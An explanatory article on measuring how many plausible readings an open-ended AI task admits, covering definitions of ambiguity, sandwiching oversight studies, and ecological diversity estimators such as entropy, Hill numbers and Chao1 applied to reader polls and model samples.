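# Measuring how many plausible interpretations an open-ended AI task admits

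## What it means for a task to have several interpretations

People now give AI systems a lot of work in ordinary language, such as writing up results, fixing a page, or finding out whether a new policy worked. Such instructions leave things out, so two competent people can take the same instruction and do different jobs, and an AI system can do a third. This is a nuisance for users and a worse problem for researchers who study oversight, which means directing and checking AI work that is hard for people to judge. If the people in an experiment never agreed on what the task was, a bad score may have little to do with oversight. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how many interpretations a task has, if possible before anyone judges an attempt at it.

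A reading, or interpretation, is an account of what a task requires that is precise enough to tell some acceptable results from unacceptable ones. In an invented example, a manager writes to an assistant, "Tell me whether our customer support got better last quarter." Twenty people read the message, and each restates what the manager wants to know. Their answers, also invented, fall into six groups.

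| What "better" means | Readers |
|---|---|
| Faster replies | 9 |
| Higher customer satisfaction | 5 |
| Fewer repeat contacts | 3 |
| Lower cost | 1 |
| Fewer escalations | 1 |
| Better than competitors | 1 |

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose that last quarter the company answered its customers faster but the customers liked the answers less. Nine readers would report an improvement and five would report a decline, all of them correctly. An instruction is ambiguous in this way when it supports two or more readings that call for different results. Sometimes the readings happen to give the same answer, which *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls latent ambiguity. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" may get the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Similarly, if all six of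 the manager's figures had improved, every reader would report an improvement, but their answers could differ if she asked by how much.

A task is underspecified when the instruction and its context together leave out information that decides whether a result is acceptable. All twenty readers might restate "Send the support figures to the new regional director" the same way, but none of them could carry it out if the director's name appears nowhere. Context can also supply the missing information. In a company whose support team has one published target, the median time to first reply, the manager's original message is probably clear. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a product of the query and its context, so the same words can be well specified in one context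 and underspecified in another.

Other writers define ambiguity differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity notes that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, though theorists often find it useful to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification and vagueness. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings, each leading to a complete answer, and "underspecification" for requests that nobody can fulfil without some missing fact. Its own example, "List top customers", shows that the two can be hard to separate, because the request lacks a criterion for "top" and can also be read as asking for a ranking by revenue or by count. Here, ambiguity covers any instruction with two or more readings that call for different results, whatever the cause.

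Open-endedness is harmless compared with having several interpretations. "Show me any one ticket we closed last quarter" has one interpretation, though thousands of tickets satisfy it. The test is whether the person asking has preferences about what the words leave out, as Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) state most clearly in *Position*. If she has preferences, even unspoken ones, a result that misses them is a failure, and Wagner and colleagues call the underspecification pragmatic. If she has none, as in "use any reasonable color scheme", variation is fine by design, and they call the underspecification indifferent.

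Wagner and colleagues list two awkward cases for that test. A requester may have latent preferences, which she discovers only on seeing a result, as when the manager receives a careful report on reply times and realises that she cared about satisfaction all along. Or she may delegate, as when someone says "handle the deployment" and adopts the engineer's judgment as her own, within limits. In either case, twenty readers would disagree about what the request meant. From their disagreement alone, we could not tell whether the requester had one interpretation in mind, had none yet, or was happy to let a competent person choose.

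A task's difficulty is separate from how many interpretations it has. The question "Did the new ticketing software cause the fall in median reply time?" has essentially one reading, but a good analyst might work on it for weeks without answering it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on correct answers, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they know. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment goes systematically wrong. The paper cites the luminiferous aether, the medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence, even though they understood the question.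 The manager's request is nearly the opposite case, because it has six readings and a junior analyst with database access could settle several of them in an afternoon.

### Two formal definitions

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) splits a problem statement into requirements $R$, which any acceptable solution must meet, and context $C$, which may influence preferences among solutions. Let $H$ be the set of all solutions that meet $R$, and let $H^*$ be the set the requester would accept. The task is ambiguous if $H$ is a proper superset of $H^*$, meaning that the requester would reject at least one solution that meets every stated requirement.

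In the example, $H$ contains reports on reply times, satisfaction, cost and so on. If the manager would accept only a report on satisfaction, $H^*$ is much smaller than $H$ and the request is ambiguous. The definition does not count open-endedness alone as ambiguity. When any closed ticket will do, $H$ equals $H^*$, however many tickets there are.

This definition doesn't count readings, though. Two reports on reply times and one on satisfaction are three members of $H$, and nothing shows that the first two belong together. $H$ doesn't depend on context either, so the request at the company with the published target stays ambiguous until somebody adds the target to $R$. Almost any unstated expectation, such as that the report should not run to 400 pages, makes $H$ larger than $H^*$, so nearly everything people write counts as ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues also treat whether a solution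 meets the requirements as "an unquestionable truth", but many readers of the manager's message would deny that a report on cost answers the question. Finally, only the requester knows $H^*$, and if her preferences are latent, even she doesn't know it.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, treat each interpretation of a programming task as a program. A task description $d$ has a set of feasible interpretations $I(d) = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}$, which includes the intended program $P^*$. The description is underspecified when the set has more than one member. Two programs count as the same interpretation if they return the same output on every input in a test set $T$.

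One paper describes a benchmark task that asks for the maximum value in a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings. A program might return the largest number or the largest integer. The model in the paper consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, but the benchmark's hidden tests required the largest integer.

The two programs give different outputs here, so their readings can be counted separately. The count depends on $T$, because if every test list held only integers, the two programs would agree on every test and the ambiguity would go undetected. Any count of readings needs an equivalence rule for when two restatements, answers or programs count as the same reading, and in ordinary prose that rule is a judgment call. Someone who grouped "fewer repeat contacts" and "fewer escalations" under "problems solved the first time" would count five readings of the manager's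 request instead of the six in the table.

The definition also leaves "feasible" to the judgment of whoever applies it, and it assigns no weights, so a reading that nine people share counts the same as a reading that one person holds. It counts two programs that break ties differently as two interpretations even if the requester doesn't care about ties, whereas Kobalczyk and colleagues' comparison of $H$ with $H^*$ would ignore that difference. A usable measure needs to draw on both approaches, with a way to tell readings apart and some evidence that the differences matter to the requester.

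### Ambiguity is not a model's uncertainty

Both definitions deliberately leave out any model, because the spread of a language model's outputs over several runs can overstate or understate a task's ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that a model's outputs can range more widely than the acceptable solutions even on a perfectly clear task, because the model hallucinates or the problem is too hard for it. Richter and Papadakis warn that a model can also return the same interpretation every time when the description has several, a failure they call semantic collapse.

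*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests uncertainty measures on 539 triplets of matched questions, which GPT-5 drafted and human annotators corrected. One version of each question has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The third omits enough context that no interpretation is more defensible than the others. Across all the families of uncertainty measure in the study, scores rose when a question had several right answers and fell when it was ambiguous. The five models tested are now old, and short factual questions are very different from a manager's request, but a score that falls when a question is made ambiguous is still a poor measure of ambiguity.

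In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) take the rival view that the definition should include the model. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film, but a model that knows only one of the films has no alternative to act on. They therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question admits, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model knows. Model ambiguity seems right for deciding whether that model should stop and ask, but world ambiguity is the relevant quantity for grading a task before a study in which people will read it too. Counting correct answers can also overstate how many interpretations an open-ended task has, since a request to name a desert animal has many correct answers but only one reading.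 Even model ambiguity differs from uncertainty, because a model's wrong guesses add to its uncertainty but not to its model ambiguity.

### Sandwiching and the shared reading

The studies that most need a measure of how many interpretations a task admits follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set it out as a procedure and ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers want to know whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, but in that situation nobody is left to check the supervision. Sandwiching addresses this by setting aside someone who can check it.

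1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people and less capable than experts. Cotra's illustration is medical advice, with clinicians as the experts.
2. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, using whatever oversight technique is on trial. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
3. They go on until they are convinced that the model performs well.
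4. Only then do the experts come in. They review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the cycle, until they can say whether any technique of that kind is good enough and how harmful its failures are.

Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts as people who "understand the task and are well aligned" and who lack only some skill or knowledge. The procedure depends heavily on their understanding the task. An overseer might take the manager's request to be about reply times, question the model closely, catch two errors and end up with a sound analysis of reply times. If the expert takes the request to be about satisfaction and marks the report wrong, the study records a failure of oversight, although the overseer supervised the work well. Oversight can also appear to succeed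 by accident, if the overseer accepts a bad analysis of reply times that concludes "yes" and the expert's figures on satisfaction also lead to "yes". The score measures the quality of oversight only if the model that does the work, the overseer and the expert all interpret the request the same way.

Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with a fixed answer key to keep their experiment simple. This still relies on the same assumption, because whoever wrote the key chose a reading that everyone else has to match. The risk of a mismatch is modest with multiple-choice questions, since the options rule out most other readings.

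More recent work on open-ended tasks ensures that the overseer and evaluator share one interpretation by giving both the same text. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) took real websites, had language models write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as the user's true intent. A user, usually simulated, opens with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and answers questions with the document in mind. The score is the share of the document's requirements that the final specification meets. This makes scoring straightforward and suits the researchers' aim of helping users spell out their intent before the model acts. But it excludes cases where an overseer and an expert sincerely understand the request differently, which are fairly common outside the laboratory.

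### Why measure before anyone judges an output

An expert's verdict that a report is wrong doesn't show whether the overseer made a mistake or did a different task correctly. Researchers can sometimes find out afterwards, with extra work. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written which. On 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), at least one label failed this review because the annotator who had chosen it no longer stood by the reasons. Yet an average of about 1.5 different labels per item survived. The data therefore contained both mistakes and legitimate differences, and separating them took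 written reasons and a second round of judgments. The sentence pairs came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the error rate is weak evidence about ordinary data. Some annotators may also have dropped a defensible label after reading their colleagues' arguments.

Grading criteria can also have several plausible interpretations. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), six human and AI raters marked essays for the Thai bar exam. They agreed on which citation a candidate had failed to name but still gave different marks, because the regulation did not settle which band such an answer belonged in. One rater took the strict view on all three contested answers, two took the generous view, and the three AI judges marked somewhere in between. The study attributes the variance to the rubric rather than the raters. An agreement score alone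 would have made the graders look careless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) raises the same problem for checks on AI judges, where an ambiguous item or criterion can have more than one correct rating.

Nahum and colleagues prove that answers can stand in for readings under two conditions: each reading leads to exactly one answer, and no two readings lead to the same answer. The manager's request meets neither condition. Two analysts who read it the same way can give different answers because one made a mistake, and two who read it differently can both answer yes. Sorting tasks by how far the judges disagreed also introduces bias, because disagreement partly reflects how badly the oversight went. Researchers who sort this way then report oversight results on a sample chosen partly by those results. A measure taken before any output exists avoids this bias,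 though it may have other faults.

One way to get such a measure is to poll readers, like the twenty above, and use their disagreement as the score. Another is to have annotators write out every interpretation they think the task supports. A cheaper method is to sample restatements of the task from language models and group the ones that mean the same thing. Pu and colleagues start from a clear task and delete a piece of information, so they know what is missing without having to estimate it.

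## Turning a set of readings into a number

After polling readers or sampling a model, a researcher sorts the restatements into groups and counts how many fall in each. Most formulas for summarising such counts come from ecology, where the groups are species and the items counted are captured animals. The twenty readers of the manager's request give counts of 9, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1.

### Deciding which readings are the same

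All of the formulas require the texts to be grouped by an equivalence rule first. The usual rule for ordinary prose is mutual entailment, under which two texts have the same meaning if each implies the other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which compares texts in pairs and greedily assigns each one to a group it matches. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) also formally requires the groups to form a partition, so that every text has exactly one meaning. But people sometimes combine meanings in one text. If a reader restates the request as "faster replies and happier customers," that restatement either fits two of the six groups or requires a seventh.

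Suppose two colleagues re-sort the twenty restatements. The first merges "fewer repeat contacts" with "fewer escalations". The second splits the nine people who wrote about faster replies, because five meant the first reply to a customer and four meant every reply. Counting the original sorting, the formulas below then give three sets of figures for the same twenty people.

| Measure | Merged (9, 5, 4, 1, 1) | Original (9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1) | Split (5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1) |
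|---|---|---|---|
| Readings seen | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| Effective number of readings | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Chance that two readers agree | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.195 |
| The same, corrected for sample size | 0.274 | 0.258 | 0.153 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Count adjusted for coverage | 5.6 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Chao1 estimate of all readings | 5.95 | 8.85 | 9.85 |

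The merger removes a sixth of the readings but lowers the Chao1 estimate by a third, because that estimate depends on how many readings appeared only once. The split does not change coverage, but it lowers the corrected chance of agreement by about 40% because it breaks up the largest group.

How programs are grouped depends on the test inputs. Richter and Papadakis replaced their benchmarks' test inputs with 1,000 that a language model generated, then recounted the underspecified tasks where all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs counted as the same wrong interpretation. The share of such tasks rose by 3% to 14% on most benchmarks and fell by about half on one.

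Immunologists face the same problem when they sort immune cells into families with a common ancestor. Pelissier, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, compared three sorting methods and concluded that diversity figures should not be compared across samples sorted by different methods. But diversity varied across the samples in similar ways under each method, and entropy kept the samples' rank order most stable. If that carries over to readings, a researcher who applies one rule to every task can probably trust the ranking of tasks more than the figure for any single task.

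### Count, entropy and agreement

The raw count is the number of different readings that turned up, here 6, and a single eccentric reader can raise it.

Shannon entropy weights each reading by its share of readers. With $p_i$ for the share holding reading $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the manager's request, the terms are 0.359 for the nine readers, 0.347 for the five, 0.285 for the three and 0.150 for each of the three lone readers, which add up to 1.44 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Entropy measures how surprising the next reader's interpretation would be, on average, to someone who already knew the shares. It is zero when everyone agrees, and would be 1.79 if all six readings were equally common. The lone readers account for almost a third of the total, although they are 15% of the readers.

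*Diversity from genes to ecosystems* explains that entropy measures uncertainty about which type one will draw, not the number of types. To convert an entropy $H$ into a number of readings, we find how many equally common readings would have the same entropy. This effective number is $e^H$, so the manager's request, with an entropy of 1.44, has about 4.2 effective readings.

The effective number also scales as a count should. Suppose a second department reads the request in six ways, all different from the first department's but in the same proportions. Pooling the two departments should double the diversity, a requirement that *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls the replication principle. The effective number doubles from 4.2 to 8.4, while the entropy rises only from 1.44 to 2.13.

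The third measure is the chance that two readers picked at random share a reading:

$$A = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.45^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.295$$

This is slightly too high as an estimate for the wider population, because it counts each reader as agreeing with themselves. Twenty readers make 400 ordered pairs, of which 118 agree, including 20 that pair a reader with themselves. Removing those 20 leaves 98 agreeing pairs out of 380, or 0.258.

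Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, build their measure on the chance that two annotators disagree. They prove that the uncorrected estimate of this chance is too low on average. When all $n$ annotators give a substantive answer, their formula for the average estimate reduces to the true value times $1 - 1/n$. The estimate is therefore 5% too low on average with twenty readers and 20% too low with five.

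Klugmann and Kondermann also account for people who cannot answer. They define ambiguity as the chance that an annotator either finds the task unsolvable or finds it solvable but gives a different answer from a second annotator who also finds it solvable. If all twenty readers of "Send the support figures to the new regional director" reply that they can't tell who is meant, the request scores 1, the maximum. If "can't tell" counted as an ordinary answer, the request would look completely clear, because all the readers agree.

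Count, effective number and agreement all belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

According to *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, the order $q$ sets how sensitive the measure is to how common each type is. Order 0 is the raw count of types. Order 1, taken as a limit, is the exponential of entropy. Order 2 is one divided by the chance that two random draws are of the same type, which strongly discounts rare types. The manager's request scores 6, 4.2 and 3.4 at orders 0, 1 and 2.

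The choice of order can reverse a comparison between two tasks. A request that splits twenty readers evenly among four readings scores 4 at every order. The manager's request is more ambiguous than that one by raw count and, narrowly, by effective number, but less ambiguous by agreement. Agreement is the most useful of the three measures for an oversight study. An overseer and an expert drawn from the manager's pool of readers would interpret the request the same way only about a quarter of the time, which also limits how well they could score.

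### Readings that nobody mentioned

A twenty-first reader might interpret the request in a seventh way. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) describe this problem as drawing some coloured balls from an urn and then estimating what share of the balls has a colour not yet drawn. That share is the missing mass, and coverage is the rest.

The standard estimate goes back to Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) recounts, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Take any reading with share $p$. The chance that exactly one of $n$ readers holds it is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. The chance that the last reader holds it and nobody before them did is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is smaller by a factor of $n$. Adding up over all readings, the chance that the last reader brings something new equals the expected number of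 readings seen exactly once, divided by $n$. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives this derivation, and the estimate comes from replacing the expected number with the observed one, $f_1$:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{3}{20} = 0.85$$

The six readings account for an estimated 85% of what people would say, so the next reader has roughly a 15% chance of saying something new. This estimate is rough. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is at least about $0.608/n$ in the worst case. The bound strictly applies only to large samples, but at $n = 20$ it gives a typical error of about 0.17, which is more than the 0.15 being estimated.

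Dividing the raw count by coverage gives an estimate of the total number of readings, seen and unseen:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1} = \frac{6 \times 20}{17} = 7.1$$

This assumes the unseen readings are, on average, as common as the seen ones. They are probably rarer, which is why nobody mentioned them. If each unseen reading were held by 1% of people, the missing 15% would contain fifteen readings.

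Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, also uses $f_2$, the number of readings seen exactly twice. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show how it follows if the number of times each type turns up has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. The ratio $f_1/f_0$ is then about $\lambda$ and $f_2/f_1$ is about $\lambda/2$, so the number of unseen types, $f_0$, is about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Nobody's reading of the manager's request turned up exactly twice, so this would mean dividing by zero. The bias-corrected version avoids the problem:

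$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao1}} = k + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)} = 6 + \frac{19}{20} \cdot \frac{3 \times 2}{2} = 8.85$$

Two other estimators in the review, the first-order and second-order jackknife, give 9 and 12. The data therefore support anything from about 7 readings to about 12. The estimates are also sensitive to a single reader's choice. If one of the five readers who chose satisfaction had chosen lower cost instead, Chao1 would drop from 8.85 to 6.5. Schmitz and Rahmann find that simple estimators of this kind give good lower bounds in several of their simulations but tend to underestimate the number of types when samples are small and some types are much more common than others.

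Entropy also needs a correction. A reading with a true share of 5% has a 36% chance of being missed by all twenty readers. When it does appear, its observed share averages 7.8%, by a formula in Lee and Böhme, because the observed shares add up to 100% even when some readings are missing. The Chao-Shen estimator corrects for both effects. It scales each observed share down by the coverage, then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a reading of that size would have appeared at all, so that the rare readings seen also account for those missed. For the manager's request, this raises the entropy from 1.44 to 1.67 nats and the effective number from 4.2 to 5.3.

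### How far off small samples are

Ecologists and statisticians developed these corrections for counts of species and similar data. Papers from 2025 and 2026 test them, and newer variants, on language models, counting the different meanings among a model's answers to a question. Ten samples per question is typical. McCabe and colleagues calculate that, under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest rare, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

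In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each question in five question-answering datasets and treated the number of distinct meanings among them as the true count. They then tried to estimate that count from fewer answers. Their own estimator, SHADE, combines coverage with a measure of how strongly the answers imply one another. The table gives the average error in the number of meanings.

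| Answers sampled | Raw count | Count adjusted for coverage | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.44 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

With ten answers, even the best method is off by three meanings on average, and the coverage adjustment removes only about a tenth of the error in the raw count. The true errors may be larger, because a hundred answers can also miss meanings. A more accurate count also wasn't always better for catching wrong answers, its intended purpose. With ten answers, uncorrected entropy caught them slightly better than SHADE.

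An error in entropy that looks small can mean a large error in the effective number. McCabe and colleagues compared ten-sample estimates of entropy with a reference from 100 samples, for five models of at most 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Across the twenty combinations, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 2.04 for uncorrected entropy and from 0.06 to 0.83 for their corrected version, which had a lower error in every combination. The largest uncorrected error, 2.04, corresponds to a typical miss of 1.4 nats, which puts the effective number off by a factor of about four. The largest corrected error, 0.83, puts it off by a factor of about two and a half.

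Their experiment took the grouping of answers as given. They warn that a rule that separates answers over trivial differences in wording can make the final figure too high, even though the entropy formula alone tends to make it too low. The two errors might cancel, but there is no guarantee that they will.

McCabe and Huang avoided the grouping problem by simulating 72 distributions whose true entropy they knew, with ten draws from each. When there were at most ten types, uncorrected entropy was typically off by 0.33 to 0.37 nats, depending on the shape of the distribution, and their own method, SENECA, was off by 0.25 to 0.33. With twenty or more types, the errors rose to 0.81 to 1.39 nats for uncorrected entropy and 0.49 to 0.60 for SENECA. No unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and the methods with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample. With an error of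 half a nat, an effective number of 4 could be estimated as low as 2.4 or as high as 6.6.

An estimate can also use outside information. Ciosek and colleagues start with a belief about how many meanings a question is likely to have, learned from a separate set of questions, and update it as answers arrive. Their method detects hallucinations as well as the earlier one does, using 59% as many samples. Part of the gain comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, which human readers can't supply. The estimate also depends a good deal on the starting belief. For the manager's request, the basic version of their formula, with a uniform prior over the shares, gives an expected entropy of 1.50 nats if exactly six readings exist and 1.82 if ten do, from the same twenty readers.

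### When every sample agrees

If all the samples fall into one group, $f_1$ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is 100%, whether there were three hundred samples or two. A bound is more informative here. Suppose that the other readings together have probability $\epsilon$. The chance that $k$ independent samples all miss them is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To rule out a missing share of $\epsilon$ or more with confidence $1-\delta$, that chance has to be at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-\epsilon)$ is negative, gives the bound that Richter and Papadakis use:

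$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), if ten samples all agree, other readings could still have a combined probability of up to 26%. With twenty agreeing samples, the limit is 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 agreeing samples, and getting it below 1% takes 299. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a benchmark of 378 short programming tasks, Richter and Papadakis put the cost at about \$13 for ten samples per task and over \$391 for three hundred. They save some money by stopping as soon as a second interpretation appears, so only the tasks that look clear get the full number of samples.

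The bound holds only if the samples are independent. Richter and Papadakis worried that a provider might return stored answers, so they sampled in separate sessions with different access keys. Readings from colleagues who have discussed the manager's message aren't independent either. The bound also applies only to the source of the samples. Three hundred agreeing outputs from one model are strong evidence of what that model will do, but they can't show that people would read the task the same way.

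### Long tasks

Estimating the total number of readings becomes impractical as tasks grow. "Find out whether the new returns policy worked" leaves open which period to study, what to compare it with, whether to include business customers, and whether success means lower costs or happier buyers, among other choices. Eight independent choices with two options each produce $2^8 = 256$ readings.

Polling twenty readers reveals little about a task with 256 equally common readings. On average, they would produce about nineteen different readings, nearly all seen only once. In 47% of such polls, all twenty people would differ, and computing the adjusted count would require dividing by zero. But if each person also picks an option for each of the eight choices, every choice gets twenty votes, which is plenty to tell an even split from near-unanimity.

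Entropy suits this approach because the entropies of independent choices add up. An even two-way choice has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Eight of them total 5.55 nats, and $e^{5.55}$ is 256 again. If 90% of readers favour the same option on every choice, the raw count is still 256, but the entropy per choice falls to 0.33 nats and the effective number for the whole task falls to 13.5. The chance that two readers agree on everything rises from 0.4% to 20%. Entropy per choice also makes it possible to compare short and long tasks fairly, and it shows which choice the requester should settle first.

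Choices in real tasks are seldom independent. A reader who thinks the returns policy was meant to cut costs may also prefer a longer period, in which case adding the entropies of the two choices overstates the total. Some choices arise only after a particular answer to an earlier one. Of the manager's twenty readers, only the five who thought of satisfaction would need to choose between two customer surveys. If they are equally likely to choose either survey, the extra choice adds 0.69 nats for a quarter of the readers, or 0.17 nats overall.

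Someone also has to draw up the list of choices, and that list, like the equivalence rule, determines which differences between readings count. Adding ten choices on which everyone agrees, such as the report's language, lowers the average entropy without making the task any clearer. Publishing the list with the entropy of each choice is therefore safer than publishing the average alone.

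## The view that disagreement among readers is the measure

On one view, ambiguity is the variety of interpretations that people reach when they read the same words separately. Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about how software designers find out what their clients want, call it "diversity of interpretation". If this view is right, a poll of readers measures ambiguity directly, and the main risk is polling too few readers or the wrong ones.

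A strong reason to accept this view is that a grammatical check flags far too much ambiguity. Nearly every pronoun in a technical document could refer to several nouns, but most of the time nobody is confused. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) showed two such sentences to 13 people with software backgrounds. In "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", all 13 took "it" to be the prototype. In a sentence about a "MANUAL schema" that models a system's behavior "when it is in manual override mode", seven took "it" to be the schema and six the behavior. A grammatical check would flag both sentences because each offers more than one candidate.

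Nobody has obvious authority to overrule the readers. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, argue that if a reader finds a statement ambiguous, no expert can prove that it is clear. Disagreement is also not always due to carelessness. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that for many pairs of sentences, people kept disagreeing about whether one implied the other even when the researchers collected more judgments and supplied more context.

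The view also suits oversight studies, where researchers need to know how often an overseer and an expert would read a task the same way. They can estimate this by polling similar people, without having to decide what the task "really" means.

### The ambiguity poll

Gause and Weinberg describe their method in a book chapter that appeared online as *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014). They compare two instructions. One asks for a straight pencil line and specifies the model of pencil and the line's length, width and position to within a quarter of a millimetre. The other is "Design a transportation device." When they gave the pencil task to large groups, everyone drew a single line, with minor differences in length and placement.

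Roughly a thousand people each had one minute to think of a concept for the transportation device and then estimated its manufacturing cost. Their estimates ran from \$10 to \$1.5 billion, a ratio of 150 million to one (the online text misprints it as 1.5 billion to one). Gause and Weinberg propose this ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest as a measure of ambiguity, provided that the people polled are well informed.

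They also used it on a real project. A manufacturer of precision electrical components was considering an automated system to handle requests for catalogue information, and its president had heard the cost described as anything from "moderately inexpensive" to "moderately expensive". Fourteen qualified people independently estimated the cost. The lowest estimate was \$15,000 and the highest was \$3 million, a ratio of 200 to one. The president halted the feasibility study until someone could give him a less ambiguous requirement.

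That was probably a sensible decision whatever caused the spread, since nobody could tell him what he would be paying for. But cost estimates are only a proxy for interpretations. Gause and Weinberg assume that people who had all designed the same device would give similar estimates, and for many tasks they wouldn't. "Did the new ticketing software cause the fall in median reply time?" has essentially one reading, yet one analyst might allow two days for it and another six weeks. The twenty readers of the manager's request about customer support could just as easily hold six different readings and give nearly identical estimates, since checking reply times and checking satisfaction scores might each take an afternoon.

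The ratio also depends only on the two most extreme respondents. Adding respondents can raise it but never lower it, so the figures for a thousand people and for fourteen aren't comparable. A ratio between, say, the upper and lower quartiles would be steadier.

Some of the spread may be harmless open-endedness, since variety matters only if the client would reject some of the results. A client who would be happy with any transportation device can accept a skateboard or a ferry. In another chapter, Gause and Weinberg show an igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station as three responses to one request for a way to protect a small group of people from their environment, and they call all three effective solutions to the problem as stated.

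The poll does have one large advantage: its numerical answers can be compared without a rule for deciding which ones are equivalent. It also takes very little effort, so it works well as an early warning. Asking each person to add a sentence describing what they had in mind would show whether the estimates differ mainly between people who interpreted the task differently or mainly among people who interpreted it the same way.

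### Nocuous ambiguity

A group centred on the Open University in Britain asked readers directly for their interpretations. The researchers call an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret it differently enough that misunderstanding is likely, and innocuous if nearly everyone reads it the same way. Chantree and colleagues published the idea in 2006, and Willis and colleagues developed it in 2008. The fullest account is Chantree's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*.

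Chantree took 138 phrases from real software requirements. In each, "and" or "or" joins two words, and a modifier could apply to both or only to the nearer one. Seventeen people working in academia, all with specialist knowledge of computing, judged each phrase without seeing the surrounding text or each other's answers. Given three choices, they applied the modifier to both words in 41% of the 2,325 usable judgments, applied it only to the nearer word in 25%, and called the phrase ambiguous enough to mislead in 34%.

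The number seventeen came from a calculation about careless answers. If $N$ judges were only guessing between two readings, the chance that $M$ or fewer of them would land on a given side is

$$\frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\binom{N}{m}$$

Chantree wanted the chance that guessing judges would appear to agree, with up to two stray answers, to be below 5%. Eleven judges are enough, because $(1 + 11 + 55)/2048$ is 3.3%. He expected about a third of answers to be "ambiguous", which wouldn't help choose between the two readings, so he raised eleven by half and rounded up to 17. The calculation is a little generous because no correct answer is fixed in advance, so guessers could appear to agree on either reading, which doubles the chance to 6.5%.

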